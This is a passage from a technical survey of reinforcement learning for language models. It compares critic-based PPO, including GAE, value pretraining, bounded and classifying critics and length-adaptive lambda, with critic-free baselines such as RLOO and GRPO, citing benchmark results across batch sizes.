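The parameter $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, sets how fast the weights shrink. Suppose an answer has three tokens, the critic predicts 0.4, 0.7 and 0.6 before each of them, and the answer is correct, earning a reward of 1. Without discounting, the changes are 0.3, −0.1 and 0.4. With $\lambda = 0$, the first token's advantage is its own change, 0.3. With $\lambda = 1$, the intermediate predictions cancel and the advantage is the reward minus the first prediction, 1 − 0.4 = 0.6. With $\lambda = 0.5$, the advantage is 0.3 − 0.05 + 0.1 = 0.35.

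At $\lambda = 1$, the critic's errors cannot bias the gradient, because its prediction serves only as a baseline. But the estimate is noisy, since it includes the randomness from sampling every later token. A smaller $\lambda$ reduces this noise but relies on the critic's predictions for later prefixes.

Language-model trainers took the usual setting, $\lambda = 0.95$, from control. It suits HalfCheetah, which gives a reward after every action, because nearly two-thirds of the weight falls on the next 20 actions, or one second of running. In text, the only reward comes at the end. Its weight in the advantage of a token 100 positions earlier is $0.95^{100}$, or about 0.006. For a token 1,000 positions earlier, the weight is about $5 \times 10^{-23}$, so that token's advantage consists of the critic's value estimates over the next few dozen tokens.

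The decay does harm only when a small $\lambda$ is combined with an inaccurate critic. Bai, Wang and colleagues (2026) prove in *Li²SAO* that if the critic's values are exact, GAE gives the correct gradient on average for any $\lambda$ above 0.

### A poor start

Trainers often start the critic from a reward model, which already outputs a single number. But that model learns to score only complete responses, and it tends to score a prefix lower the less complete it is. As a critic, it therefore predicts rising values along a response whether or not the reasoning is right. Most of the changes $\delta_t$ are slightly positive and add up, so early tokens get larger advantages than late ones. Yuan and colleagues blame this bias for the shrinking answers, since their answer checker did not score answers by length.

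Their remedy is *value pretraining*. They freeze the policy, sample responses from it, and train the critic on the final rewards until its predictions fit well. They then start training the policy.

Starting the critic from an ordinary language model causes a different problem. The output layer for values is new and untrained, and its gradient can be so large that it shrinks the updates to all the other layers, because trainers usually cap the size of the whole gradient. *S3AC* found that in a 35-billion-parameter model, the new layer accounted for over 99 percent of the squared size of the gradient in the first ten updates, despite having only 2,048 parameters.

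Starting the new layer's weights much closer to zero reduced the critic's early loss from 0.72 to 0.45. Raising the gradient cap from 1 to 10 reduced the share of capped updates from 99.7 to 12.5 percent but left the final loss unchanged, possibly because the Adam optimizer largely cancels any constant rescaling of the gradient.

The data used to pretrain the critic also matters. Only 5.0 percent of the initial policy's responses longer than 24,000 tokens were correct, compared with 61.8 percent late in training. A critic that sees only the initial policy's responses can learn to treat long answers as wrong, just when the policy needs to learn to write them. *S3AC* therefore mixes responses from policies of different strengths. This made the critic more accurate early in training and the policy better at the end, though the mixed data set also differed in size, which may have contributed.

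Bai and colleagues measured how well a critic predicts without pretraining. They used *explained variance*, which is 1 minus the ratio of the variance of the critic's errors to the variance of its targets. A perfect critic scores 1, and one that always predicts the average scores 0. They updated the critic alone ten times before the policy began to learn. At that point, the critic scored about −3 on mathematics and −5 on mathematics with a Python tool, and it took roughly 20 to 26 more steps to reach 0.

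The 4-billion-parameter model initially fell well behind one trained with GRPO. On mathematics without tools, it trailed by 11.1 points at step 200 and by 1.7 at step 500. With the tool, it trailed by 6.0 points at step 100 but led by 1.4 at step 500.

The repair begins with GRPO. For the first 60 to 150 steps, the model writes eight responses per prompt. The policy learns from GRPO's advantages, while the critic learns to predict how far each response's reward will be from the group average. Once the critic can reliably tell successful responses from failures, training switches to GAE with one response per prompt. At step 500, this version scored 67.0 percent without tools, compared with 63.6 for GRPO and 61.9 for the critic without the repair. With the tool, the scores were 64.6, 61.8 and 63.2, in the same order.

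### Targets that copy the critic's errors

Many PPO programs train the critic towards its own old prediction plus the GAE advantage:

$$\hat V^{\text{target}}_t = \hat V_{\text{old}}(s_t) + \hat A_t$$

With $\lambda = 1$, this target is the final reward. With $\lambda = 0.95$ and a distant reward, it consists almost entirely of the critic's old predictions for nearby prefixes, so training mostly fits the critic to its own earlier outputs.

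Information about the final reward can still spread backwards, by roughly 20 tokens per round of updates. At that rate, the information would need about 500 rounds to reach the start of a 10,000-token response, unless the network generalizes from other prefixes. A HalfCheetah run with 156,000 gradient steps is long enough for this, but a language-model run with a few hundred steps may not be.

Yuan and colleagues therefore use *decoupled GAE*, with $\lambda = 1$ for the critic's targets and 0.95 for the policy's advantages. They argue that a small $\lambda$ is useful in control because many rewards add up to a noisy total, whereas a reasoning model's critic predicts only one reward with a limited range.

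They also argue that the policy's smaller $\lambda$ adds no bias, whatever critic supplies the values. This is true only of the prediction that GAE subtracts as a baseline. The predictions for later prefixes stand in for the real outcome, so their errors bias the update. Decoupling fixes the critic's targets, but the policy still depends on an accurate critic.

### Impossible values and amplified noise

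An ordinary critic can output any number, including values that no policy could achieve. Suppose the reward is 1 or 0 and the critic predicts 1.3 for some prefix. With $\lambda = 1$, a correct answer that continues from that prefix has an advantage of $1 - 1.3 = -0.3$ there, so training makes its next token less likely.

In *Best Practice Critic Optimization*, Qi and colleagues confine the prediction to the possible range. If $z$ is the output of the last layer, the value is

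$$\hat V = R_{\min} + (R_{\max} - R_{\min})\left(\tfrac12 + \tfrac1\pi \arctan z\right)$$

For rewards of 0 and 1, an output of 0 gives a value of 0.5, an output of 1 gives 0.75, and an output of 10 gives 0.97.

Normalizing the advantages after GAE can also cause problems. Many PPO implementations subtract the batch mean from the advantages and divide by their standard deviation. Suppose the policy has nearly mastered its training problems, and the remaining advantages are mostly critic errors of about 0.01. Dividing by a standard deviation of 0.01 scales these errors up to about 1, so noise drives large updates just when the policy should settle. Subtracting the mean can also reverse an advantage's sign. If the mean is 0.05, a token's advantage of 0.02 becomes negative.

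### Matching λ to the length of the response

A fixed $\lambda$ treats short and long responses very differently. ByteDance's *VAPO* (2025) adapts it to the length $L$. The weights in GAE add up to about $1/(1-\lambda)$, and *VAPO* makes this sum proportional to the length by setting it to $\alpha L$, which gives

$$\lambda = 1 - \frac{1}{\alpha L}$$

The final reward then has a weight of about $e^{-1/\alpha}$ at the first token, whatever the length. The table compares a fixed $\lambda$ with an adaptive one for $\alpha = 0.4$.

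| Response length | Final reward's weight at the first token, $\lambda = 0.95$ | Adaptive $\lambda$ | Final reward's weight at the first token, adaptive $\lambda$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 tokens | 0.006 | 0.975 | 0.08 |
| 1,000 tokens | $5 \times 10^{-23}$ | 0.9975 | 0.08 |
| 10,000 tokens | about $10^{-223}$ | 0.99975 | 0.08 |

*VAPO* adds this to value pretraining and decoupled GAE. With a 32-billion-parameter base model, it scored 60.4 on AIME 2024, while plain PPO scored 5 and DAPO, a refined version of GRPO, scored about 10 points less. The result showed that PPO with a critic could beat a strong method without one on long reasoning, but it does not isolate the critic's contribution, because *VAPO* combines seven techniques, including several rollouts per prompt and extra training on correct answers.

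### Six changes on 1,460 problems

Qi and colleagues separated the effects by changing one thing at a time. They used the test described earlier, in which a 1.5-billion-parameter model trains on 1,460 problems it can already solve. Each run lasted 1,500 rounds of 1,024 rollouts. They checked for overfitting by scoring the model on AIME 2025, which was not in the training data.

| Change | Effect |
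|---|---|
| DPPO's limit on probability changes instead of PPO's clipping | Stable at $\lambda = 1$, but unstable at $\lambda = 0.99$ |
| Values confined to the reward range | Stable at $\lambda = 0.99$; training reward approached 1 |
| Critic trained on the final reward | Steadier and faster learning |
| No normalization of advantages | Similar training reward, better AIME score |
| Reference answer shown to the critic | Faster learning, but the AIME score peaked earlier |
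| $\lambda$ matched to length, with $\alpha = 0.4$ | Faster than $\lambda = 1$, with less overfitting than $\lambda = 0.99$ |

The experiments after the first change used $\lambda = 0.99$ as a stress test, because this value lets the critic's errors reach the policy. Each change builds on those before it, so the effects might differ if the changes were made in another order. The exception is the last test, which leaves out the reference answer.

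The third change also showed that explained variance can mislead. With bootstrapped targets, it quickly approached 1 while training remained unstable. The critic was predicting its targets well, but those targets contained its own earlier predictions. Explained variance is a fairer test when measured against actual rewards.

Value pretraining did not help in this test, perhaps because a model that can already solve every problem gives the critic plenty of successes to learn from. In the larger experiments, Qi and colleagues trained only the critic for the first 15 rounds.

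Those experiments compared the full critic-based recipe with a version of GRPO that samples 16 responses per prompt. Both methods generated the same number of rollouts per round, so the critic-based method, which sampled one response per prompt, covered 16 times as many prompts. It did better than GRPO with the 1.5-billion-parameter model and 40,300 problems, and also with Qwen3-30B-A3B, a 30-billion-parameter mixture of experts. On that model's base version, the two methods did about equally well.

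The second comparison was with an older critic recipe that used decoupled GAE and length-adaptive $\lambda$ but left values unbounded and normalized the advantages. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, the older recipe stopped improving on AIME 2025 after the first 100 steps, so bounding the values and leaving the advantages unnormalized matter at this size as well. The comparison uses equal numbers of rollouts but does not count the critic's own memory and computation.

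### Critics that see the answer

A critic is needed only during training, so it can use information that the policy will never have. Suppose the reference answer is 204 and a partial solution has just derived 204. A critic given the answer can predict that success is likely, while an ordinary critic would have to check the derivation. The answer depends only on the problem, so giving it to the critic makes the correct value of any prefix easier to predict without changing that value. Researchers have similarly trained game-playing agents using critics with access to parts of the game hidden from the player.

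On the 40,300 problems, showing the critic the answer led to faster learning, higher explained variance and better AIME 2025 scores. Full official solutions also helped a little, although only about 7,300 problems had one. On the 1,460 problems, however, faster learning also meant earlier overfitting. In a test on open-ended prompts, where a language model graded responses against a list of criteria, showing the critic the criteria improved its reward predictions but not the policy.

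### Keeping up with a changing policy

Agents make the critic's task harder because their rollouts are long and asynchronous training uses data from several versions of the policy. *Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (Hou, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents SAO, a method that trains on each rollout as soon as it finishes. SAO uses one rollout per prompt, so it has no group average to serve as a baseline and depends on its critic instead.

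SAO first puts the critic through value pretraining on a large data set. It then updates the critic twice for every policy update, so that the critic's predictions keep pace with the policy. During these updates, it freezes only the critic's attention layers, which move information between tokens, because they produced most of the unusually large gradients.

SAO also changes GAE for agents. When a tool returns text, standard GAE includes changes in value at tokens the model did not write. SAO skips those tokens and compares the prediction at the last token of one turn with the prediction at the first token of the next.

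The experiments used Qwen3-30B-A3B. Like SAO, the improved GRPO in the table ignores tokens whose probability has changed too much since generation. BeyondAIME is a harder set of competition problems.

| Method | AIME 2025 | BeyondAIME |
|---|---|---|
| SAO | 97.3% | 74.8% |
| SAO with one critic update per policy update | 95.0% | 69.8% |
| SAO with all critic layers trained | 90.6% | 74.5% |
| Improved GRPO | 93.5% | 70.8% |
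| *VAPO* | 91.3% | 69.0% |
| Average of the prompt's last eight rewards instead of a critic | 79.8% | 55.3% |

Extra critic updates helped on both tests, while freezing attention made almost no difference on BeyondAIME. *VAPO*'s training collapsed after about 90 steps, although its developers had reported no crashes. Hou and colleagues attribute the collapse to stale data, which *VAPO*'s clipping failed to filter out.

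On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems, SAO solved 29.8 percent, compared with 27.0 percent for the improved GRPO and 23.0 percent before training. The lead over GRPO is 14 problems, so it is weaker evidence than the mathematics results. SAO was also part of the agent training for GLM-5.2, an open model with 750 billion parameters, 40 billion of them active for each token. This shows that critics are practical at that scale, but the study reports no comparison with a GLM-5.2 trained without one.

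Hou and colleagues also tried one value per turn. After 400 steps, the best such version scored 87.3 percent on AIME 2025, compared with 89.8 percent for a value at every token. This seems to contradict the case for Turn-PPO, which rests on the fact that the state jumps when a tool replies. But SAO's version of GAE already skips that jump, so it may get the benefit of per-turn values while keeping a value at every token.

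*S3AC* adopts frozen attention and two critic updates per policy update, and raises the critic's learning rate to five times the policy's. With a 35-billion-parameter model, its average score was 80.5 percent, compared with 76.4 percent for a modern version of GRPO. With 397 billion parameters, the scores were 87.3 and 85.1 percent. About 1.5 points of the smaller model's gain came from using the critic to predict how hard each prompt would be and favour those of medium difficulty. Each policy update took 27 to 40 percent longer than with GRPO, and the experiments did not systematically test how much results vary between training runs.

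### Checking a critic by resampling

Better policies are only indirect evidence of a better critic. We can check the critic directly by comparing its predictions with the success rates of resampled continuations. Kazemnejad and colleagues use these rates in place of a critic, but the rates also have errors. If the true chance of success is 50 percent, the typical error is 25 percentage points with four continuations, 12.5 with 16 and about 3 with 256.

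Shan and colleagues used this method to test whether critics could choose the best of several possible next steps. An ordinary critic chose correctly 60 percent of the time with two options (guessing would give 50 percent) and 20 percent of the time with eight (guessing would give 12.5 percent). Such a critic may predict well which problems are easy and still be little help in choosing the next step.

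### Critics that classify

*Start Classifying* (2026) changes only how the critic learns to estimate value. An ordinary critic outputs one value and minimizes the squared error. The paper's critic divides the range from −0.1 to 1.1 into 101 bins and outputs a probability for each. Its target is a bell curve around the observed reward, spread over two or three bins. The probability-weighted average of the bins gives a single value, which PPO uses as before.

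With a 7-billion-parameter model, the average score on five sets of competition problems rose from 15.9 to 18.7 percent, and pass@256 rose from 38.5 to 48.1 percent. Scores also improved with a 4-billion-parameter model and on search tasks. The smoothing seems to matter, because the average score was only 14.9 percent, below that of the ordinary critic, when the whole target sat in a single bin.

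The study checked both critics against 256 continuations from each of 7,680 prefixes. The classifying critic's squared error was 19 percent lower than the ordinary critic's. The difference was largest when the true chance of success was above zero but below 50 percent, where the classifying critic's error was 0.121 and the ordinary critic's was 0.296. The ordinary critic was too optimistic in that range. Too much optimism reduces the credit for a rare success, which may explain why pass@256 improved so much.

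*Start Classifying* also presents balanced advantages as a sign of a good critic. On AIME 2024, the ordinary critic gave correct rollouts an average advantage of 0.23 and incorrect ones −0.60, while the classifying critic gave 0.46 and −0.47. But an exact critic's advantages are balanced only when the policy succeeds 50 percent of the time. If the policy succeeds with probability $p$, the average penalty is $p/(1-p)$ times as large as the average credit. Balance is therefore weaker evidence of a critic's accuracy than the comparison with resampled continuations.

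### Critics that write out their reasoning

Shan and colleagues argue that ordinary critics fail partly because they must estimate a value in a single pass through the network. Theorists have constructed tasks whose values require a long sequence of calculations. Under a widely held assumption in complexity theory, a network with a fixed number of layers cannot represent these values in one pass, however wide it is. Writing out intermediate steps removes this limit. The theorem covers only these constructed tasks, so it does not show that the values of mathematics solutions are this hard to compute.

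Their experiments give the argument some support. They trained ordinary critics with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters to predict the success of one fixed policy, using ten random seeds for each size. Larger critics were hardly more accurate, and results varied sharply between seeds. Liu and colleagues had earlier found that larger critics produced better policies, which seems to conflict with this result. But the critics in that study had to track a changing policy, which may require different abilities.

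Shan and colleagues' alternative, GenAC, is a critic that writes about 300 tokens of reasoning and then a score from 0 to 10. It does this after every segment of about 120 tokens in the policy's response. Its own reward is 1 minus the squared difference between its prediction and the outcome. GenAC's accuracy improved with model size. It chose the better of two next steps 71 percent of the time and the best of eight 33 percent of the time.

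The gain for the policy was smaller. GenAC averaged 51.9 percent on six mathematics tests, but in only one run. PPO with Yuan and colleagues' repairs averaged 50.9 percent over three runs, with a best run of 51.2, and GRPO averaged 50.0.

Shan and colleagues estimated the computation for each training step relative to PPO. The figure for the classifying critic comes from *Start Classifying*, which found that each step took almost the same time as in ordinary PPO.

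| Source of the advantage | Cost per step relative to PPO |
|---|---|
| Group average (GRPO) | 0.6 |
| Ordinary critic | 1.0 |
| Classifying critic | About 1.0 |
| Critic that writes out its reasoning (GenAC) | 2.1 |
| Four continuations after every segment (VinePPO) | 4.3 |

The classifying critic therefore takes little computation to try, while GenAC takes so much more that its gains have to justify the difference. Including pretraining, GenAC's run took about 4.5 times as much computation as GRPO's. The comparison gave all methods the same number of steps, so GRPO might have closed some of the gap if it had used as much computation as GenAC. Shan and colleagues calculate that training the critic on only a small share of what it writes would cut GenAC's computation per step from 3.8 to 2.3 times that of GRPO, or from 2.1 to about 1.3 times that of PPO. They did not test how this would affect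 accuracy.

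## Replacing the critic with averages over samples

Trainers can estimate the baseline, which is how well a policy usually does, by averaging the rewards of the policy's own rollouts instead of using a critic network. This saves the memory and training time a critic needs and avoids the faults that critics develop on long text. The drawback is that every token in a response gets the same advantage, regardless of how much it affected the reward.

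### Four baselines

*Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (Winata, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) classifies RLOO, ReMax and GRPO as forms of REINFORCE. They differ mainly in their baselines.

The simplest choice is a running average of all rewards so far. If $x^s$ and $y^s$ are the prompt and response at step $s$, the baseline after $S$ steps is

$$b = \frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S} R(x^s, y^s)$$

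Using a running average of rewards as the baseline takes almost no computation, but it ignores differences between prompts. Suppose the policy solves one problem 90 percent of the time and another 10 percent of the time, and the running average is 0.5. A correct answer to the easy problem has an advantage of 0.5, although it was only 0.1 better than expected. A wrong answer to the hard problem has an advantage of −0.5 instead of −0.1. The errors cancel over many rollouts, but they add noise to each update.

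REINFORCE Leave-One-Out (RLOO) samples $k$ responses to the same prompt and compares each with the average of the others:

$$A_i = r_i - \frac{1}{k-1}\sum_{j \ne i} r_j$$

RLOO leaves each response's own reward out of its baseline, so the baseline is independent of that response and adds no bias to the gradient estimate. With two responses, RLOO makes the better one more likely and the worse one less likely, in proportion to the difference between their rewards.

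ReMax generates one extra response by always choosing the most likely token. The reward of this *greedy* response is the baseline, as *Response-Level Rewards Are All You Need for Online Reinforcement Learning in LLMs* (2025) sets out:

$$A = r - r_{\text{greedy}}$$

With a pass-or-fail reward, this baseline is always 0 or 1. If the greedy answer is wrong, a correct sample has an advantage of 1 and a wrong one has 0. If the greedy answer is right, a correct sample has 0 and a wrong one has −1. The policy therefore learns only from samples whose reward differs from that of the greedy answer. Researchers still use ReMax for comparison. *SPPO* (2026), for example, includes ReMax runs on reasoning tasks with responses of up to 8,192 tokens.

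GRPO compares each response with the mean $\bar r$ of its whole group, including itself, and divides by the group's standard deviation $\sigma_r$:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{\sigma_r}$$

A variant called Dr. GRPO leaves out the division.

### One group of four rollouts

Suppose the policy makes four attempts at a problem and only one succeeds, so the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0. For the successful attempt, RLOO's baseline is the average of the other three rewards, which is 0. For each failed attempt, it is the average of 1, 0 and 0, or 0.33. GRPO's baseline for every attempt is the mean of all four rewards, 0.25, and their standard deviation is 0.433.

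| Reward | RLOO | Dr. GRPO | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 1.73 |
| 0 (each of three) | −0.33 | −0.25 | −0.58 |

For this group, all three methods update the model in the same direction, because each gives the successful attempt three times the weight of a failed one. Including a response's own reward in the mean multiplies the expected gradient by $1 - 1/k$, here 0.75, without changing its direction.

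GRPO divides advantages by the standard deviation of the rewards for a problem, which changes how much that problem counts relative to others. If half the attempts succeed, the standard deviation is 0.5, so the division doubles the advantages. If one attempt in 16 succeeds, or 15 in 16, the standard deviation is 0.24, so the division multiplies the advantages by about four. GRPO therefore gives extra weight to problems that the policy almost always fails or almost always solves.

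When all rewards in a group are equal, every advantage is zero under RLOO and GRPO, so the group adds nothing to the policy gradient. With four attempts and a success rate of 40 percent, this happens 16 percent of the time. With 16 attempts and a success rate of 1 percent, it happens 85 percent of the time. A running average baseline would still give failed attempts a negative advantage, but if the policy never solves the problem, the resulting updates average to zero over many rollouts and contribute only noise.

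### The argument for dropping the critic

In 2024, Ahmadian and colleagues argued that preference training does not need a critic. Their reasoning has four steps:

1. A pretrained and fine-tuned model puts most of its probability on a few tokens, so gradient estimates vary little from one sample to the next.
2. Bootstrapping from a critic reduces this variance, but it also lets the critic's errors bias the gradient.
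3. When the variance is already low, the bias does more harm than the reduction in variance does good.
4. The reward comes only at the end and each token leads to exactly one next prefix, so a trainer can treat the response as a single action and needs no values for partial responses.

They tested the trade-off between bias and variance by varying $\lambda$ in PPO. With a Llama model on dialogue, reward was highest at $\lambda = 1$, which uses no bootstrapping, and fell steadily as they lowered $\lambda$ to 0.95, 0.5 and 0.

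They then compared complete methods on summaries and dialogue. The table shows the percentage of the trained model's responses that GPT-4 preferred to a reference response. The Pythia model has 6.9 billion parameters and the Llama model has 7 billion.

| Method | Summaries, Pythia | Dialogue, Pythia | Dialogue, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 67.6 | 29.2 | 32.0 |
| Policy gradient with a learned baseline | 70.4 | 36.4 | 52.3 |
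| REINFORCE with a running average | 70.7 | 37.9 | 55.3 |
| RLOO, two responses per prompt | 74.2 | 47.6 | 62.2 |
| RLOO, four responses per prompt | 77.9 | 43.7 | 64.1 |

The method in the second row still uses a learned value for every prefix, but only as a baseline, with no bootstrapping or clipping. On the Llama model, it scored 20.3 points higher than PPO. Replacing the learned baseline with a running average added another 3.0 points. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence against bootstrapping than against critics.

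In the Llama runs, PPO's responses averaged 16.5 tokens, compared with 60.6 for RLOO with four responses per prompt. Yuan and colleagues later traced shrinking responses to a poorly prepared critic, so part of PPO's deficit may come from a problem that trainers now know how to fix.

Critics became even less popular after DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, did well with GRPO. According to *To Critic Or Not To Critic*, open-source projects largely abandoned them to save memory, simplify training and avoid unreliable value estimates. But the 2024 comparison covered models of about 7 billion parameters whose responses averaged at most about 100 tokens. Reasoning models and agents write hundreds of times as much.

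### Why longer rollouts are noisier

The claim that pretraining keeps the variance low is about single tokens, and a rollout adds up the contributions of all its tokens. Without a baseline, one rollout's gradient estimate is

$$\hat g = r \sum_{t=1}^{H} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$$

where $H$ is the horizon. Whatever came before, each term in the sum averages to zero over the possible actions. The products of different terms therefore also average to zero, and the expected squared size of the sum is the sum of the expected squared sizes. If none of these exceeds $C$ and the reward lies between 0 and 1, the variance $V$ satisfies

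$$V \le CH$$

Pretraining can make $C$ small, but the bound for 60,000 tokens is still 1,000 times the bound for 60. The actual variance can be well below the bound. *To Critic Or Not To Critic* measured it at about 2 percent of the bound in HalfCheetah, mostly because rewards were below 1.

Classical tasks that give a reward at every step have a looser bound, which grows with $H^3$, because the total reward can also grow in proportion to $H$. But the true gradient can grow with the total reward, so the looser bound does not mean that these tasks are harder to learn.

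What matters for learning is the noise relative to the signal. The researchers describe a gradient estimator by two numbers. Its *alignment* $c$ is the cosine of the angle between its average and the true gradient $g$, so 1 means that enough samples would give exactly the right direction. Its *noise scale* $\nu$ is its variance divided by the squared length of its average. For an update with $B$ rollouts, the expected cosine between the estimate and the true gradient is approximately

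$$\frac{c}{\sqrt{1 + \nu/B}}$$

More rollouts shrink $\nu/B$ but cannot lift the result above $c$. This is why the better method can depend on the batch size. A critic that bootstraps usually lowers the noise scale, but its errors also lower the alignment. If PPO has both the lower noise scale and the lower alignment, GRPO may overtake it at

$$B^* = \frac{\kappa\,\nu_{\text{GRPO}} - \nu_{\text{PPO}}}{1 - \kappa}, \qquad \kappa = \left(\frac{c_{\text{PPO}}}{c_{\text{GRPO}}}\right)^2$$

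Suppose PPO has an alignment of 0.8 and a noise scale of 500, and GRPO has an alignment of 1 and a noise scale of 2,000. With 100 rollouts, the expected cosine is 0.33 for PPO and 0.22 for GRPO. With 10,000, it is 0.78 for PPO and 0.91 for GRPO. The two cosines are equal at about 2,170 rollouts.

Dividing the variance bound by the squared norm of the true gradient shows that the noise scale grows at most in proportion to the horizon, if the true gradient does not shrink as rollouts get longer. That condition held in the control tasks, but it fails when the success rate falls exponentially with rollout length, as in Fu and colleagues' calculation for chains of reasoning points. The noise scale can then grow much faster. The bound also leaves out GRPO's group baseline and PPO's bootstrapping, so it can't be used to predict the point at which one method overtakes the other.

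### PPO and GRPO at different batch sizes

Earlier comparisons between the two methods mostly used a single batch size. *VAPO*, for example, used 512 rollouts per update and SAO used 128. *To Critic Or Not To Critic*, published in November 2026, varied the batch size across more than 1,200 training runs.

| | Control | Mathematics | Terminal agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | Two layers of 64 units | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen3.5-4B |
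| Longest rollout | 5, 25 or 200 actions | 4,096 tokens | 64 turns, 65,536 tokens of context |
| Rollouts per update | 4 to 65,536 | 4 to 4,096 | 128 to 2,048 |
| Updates | 5,000 | 800 | 200 |
| Random seeds | 5 | 3 | 1 |

The control tasks are HalfCheetah and Pendulum. In Pendulum, a policy swings a pole upright. To make the tasks resemble language tasks, the researchers added up the rewards and gave the total only at the end of each episode. The terminal agents run commands in a sandbox, and hidden tests of the machine's final state determine the reward.

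PPO and GRPO trained with the same objective and the same number of rollouts per update. GRPO usually compared 16 rollouts of the same prompt or starting state, while PPO used only one of each. PPO used many recent fixes to the critic, including a length-adaptive $\lambda$. The language-model critics were also pretrained and had access to reference solutions or the hidden tests.

The setting $\alpha$ controls how much PPO bootstraps. At the first token of a long response, the observed reward is weighted about 0.00005 when $\alpha = 0.1$, 0.14 when $\alpha = 0.5$ and 0.51 when $\alpha = 1.5$. The next table shows the batch size at and above which GRPO led or tied. A lead means a difference of more than twice its standard error.

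| Task | PPO, $\alpha = 0.1$ | PPO, $\alpha = 0.5$ | PPO, $\alpha = 1.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum, 5 actions | GRPO leads from 4 | GRPO leads from 4 | GRPO leads from 4 |
| Pendulum, 25 actions | GRPO leads from 256 | GRPO leads from 1,024 | GRPO leads from 1,024 |
| Pendulum, 200 actions | GRPO leads at 65,536 | Tie at 65,536 | Tie at 65,536 |
| HalfCheetah, 5 actions | GRPO leads from 16 | GRPO leads from 16 | GRPO leads from 16 |
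| HalfCheetah, 25 actions | GRPO leads from 4,096 | Tie at 16,384 | PPO stays ahead |
| HalfCheetah, 200 actions | Tie by 65,536; PPO no longer leads from 256 | PPO stays ahead | PPO stays ahead |
| Mathematics | GRPO leads from 1,024 | Tie by 4,096; PPO no longer leads from 1,024 | Tie by 4,096; PPO no longer leads from 256 |
| Terminal agents | Not tested | Tie at 2,048 | Tie at 2,048 |

Longer horizons generally delayed the point at which GRPO caught up, and GRPO did worse on HalfCheetah than on Pendulum at every matched horizon and setting. Direct measurements fit this pattern, with GRPO's noise scale rising from 13 to 533 in Pendulum and from 144 to 4,032 in HalfCheetah as the horizon rose from 5 to 200 actions. The researchers sampled about two million rollouts at each checkpoint to estimate the true gradient, which is practical in control because the HalfCheetah policy has only 5,772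 parameters. The cosine formula predicted the measured values in HalfCheetah with a median error of 0.003.

On mathematics, the critic's benefit was small and disappeared with larger batches. With four rollouts per update, GRPO averaged 40.3 percent on five test sets and the best version of PPO averaged 43.0. With 1,024 rollouts, GRPO averaged 48.3 and PPO 48.1. The critic helped terminal agents more, based on their average scores on two test sets.

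| Rollouts per update | GRPO | PPO, $\alpha = 0.5$ | PPO, $\alpha = 1.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 29.1 | 33.8 | 32.0 |
| 512 | 32.9 | 37.5 | 38.8 |
| 2,048 | 38.9 | 39.1 | 38.5 |

These results limit each part of the 2024 argument. Critics could still help on long tasks despite low variance per token, since PPO led by up to 5.9 points when agents had 512 rollouts or fewer. The warning about bootstrapping holds best for large batches. With 4,096 rollouts on mathematics, heavily bootstrapped PPO scored 46.9 percent, more than a point below the other methods, but with four rollouts it beat GRPO by 2.1 points. When there are few rollouts to average, reducing noise can be worth some bias.

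Values for partial responses can be useful even when the only reward comes at the end. All these tasks had one final reward, and a critic still helped when rollouts were scarce. A critic can lower its value estimate partway through a rollout when the attempt goes wrong, so later steps are not penalized for the earlier mistake. The assumption that each action leads to exactly one next state also fails for agents, because a tool's reply may vary.

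The evidence on agents is weaker than it looks in the tables because it comes from one training seed. The error bars cover eight evaluations of the same trained model, so they don't measure variation between training runs. The study also used only one starting model for mathematics and one for agents. The control tasks isolate the effect of the horizon, but comparing mathematics with agents cannot, because those two settings also differ in model, reward and training method.

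### When a critic saves computation

A critic takes extra computation, but it can reduce the number of rollouts needed, and for agents the rollouts take more computation than the critic. Generation took about 80 percent of GRPO's estimated GPU time on the terminal tasks.

With 128 rollouts per update, PPO reached its score of 33.8 in an estimated 91 GPU-hours. GRPO needed 512 rollouts per update and 342 GPU-hours to reach 32.9. The PPO estimate leaves out about 50 GPU-hours for pretraining the critic, which all the PPO runs shared. Adding all of that time to this one run would raise its total to about 141 GPU-hours, still less than half of GRPO's.

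The advantage reversed at large budgets. With 2,048 rollouts per update, the methods performed equally well, but GRPO used 18 to 29 percent less computation than the two versions of PPO. On mathematics, GRPO with 1,024 rollouts had the highest average of any run and used less computation than any run with a larger batch.

*To Critic Or Not To Critic* gave every run in a setting the same number of updates, so GRPO with small batches used fewer rollouts in total. The comparison does not show whether GRPO could have caught up with more small-batch updates. The GPU-hours also leave out the processors that run the sandboxes. Counting these would favour PPO at small budgets, because the processor time grows with the number of rollouts.

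Improving the critic's predictions did not necessarily improve the policy. On mathematics, the critic with reference solutions explained 97 percent of the variance in rewards at the last token, compared with 53 percent for the critic without them. Yet the policies trained with these critics differed by at most 0.3 points on the test average. This comparison used $\alpha = 1.5$, where the policy relies relatively little on the critic's later predictions.

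### Group averages on classical control

*Learning Without Critics?* (De Oliveira, Frujeri and colleagues, 2025) tested GRPO on five standard control tasks, with the usual rewards and ten seeds for each setting. PPO with a critic clearly beat every method without one on four of the tasks, including HalfCheetah. The exception was CartPole, a short task in which a cart balances a pole. PPO often reached the maximum score on it and then got worse, possibly because the researchers had not tuned it to make smaller updates.

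On HalfCheetah, no method without a critic learned successfully at a discount factor of 1, the usual setting for text. GRPO did best at about 0.9, which puts most of the weight on roughly the next ten rewards. De Oliveira and colleagues point out that HalfCheetah was the only one of the five tasks in which rollouts couldn't end early. In the others, a fall or a success ends the rollout, which separates good attempts from bad ones. A HalfCheetah rollout always lasts 1,000 actions, and a single score for all of them gives little information about any one stride.

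The researchers suggest that GRPO suits language models better because they have a single final reward, clear endings and a strong pretrained policy. Their groups also gave a weaker basis for comparison than those in language-model training, because the eight parallel rollouts began from different random starting states, while a language model can answer the same prompt many times. Groups of eight generally did better than larger ones, which the researchers attribute to larger groups mixing unrelated rollouts.

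The batch-size results would also predict a large advantage for the critic with only eight rollouts per update. *Group Policy Gradient* (2025) reports better results for group averages in control, and *To Critic Or Not To Critic* notes that they narrow the gap with PPO there as the number of parallel rollouts increases. But HalfCheetah's critic is so small that removing it saves almost no memory.

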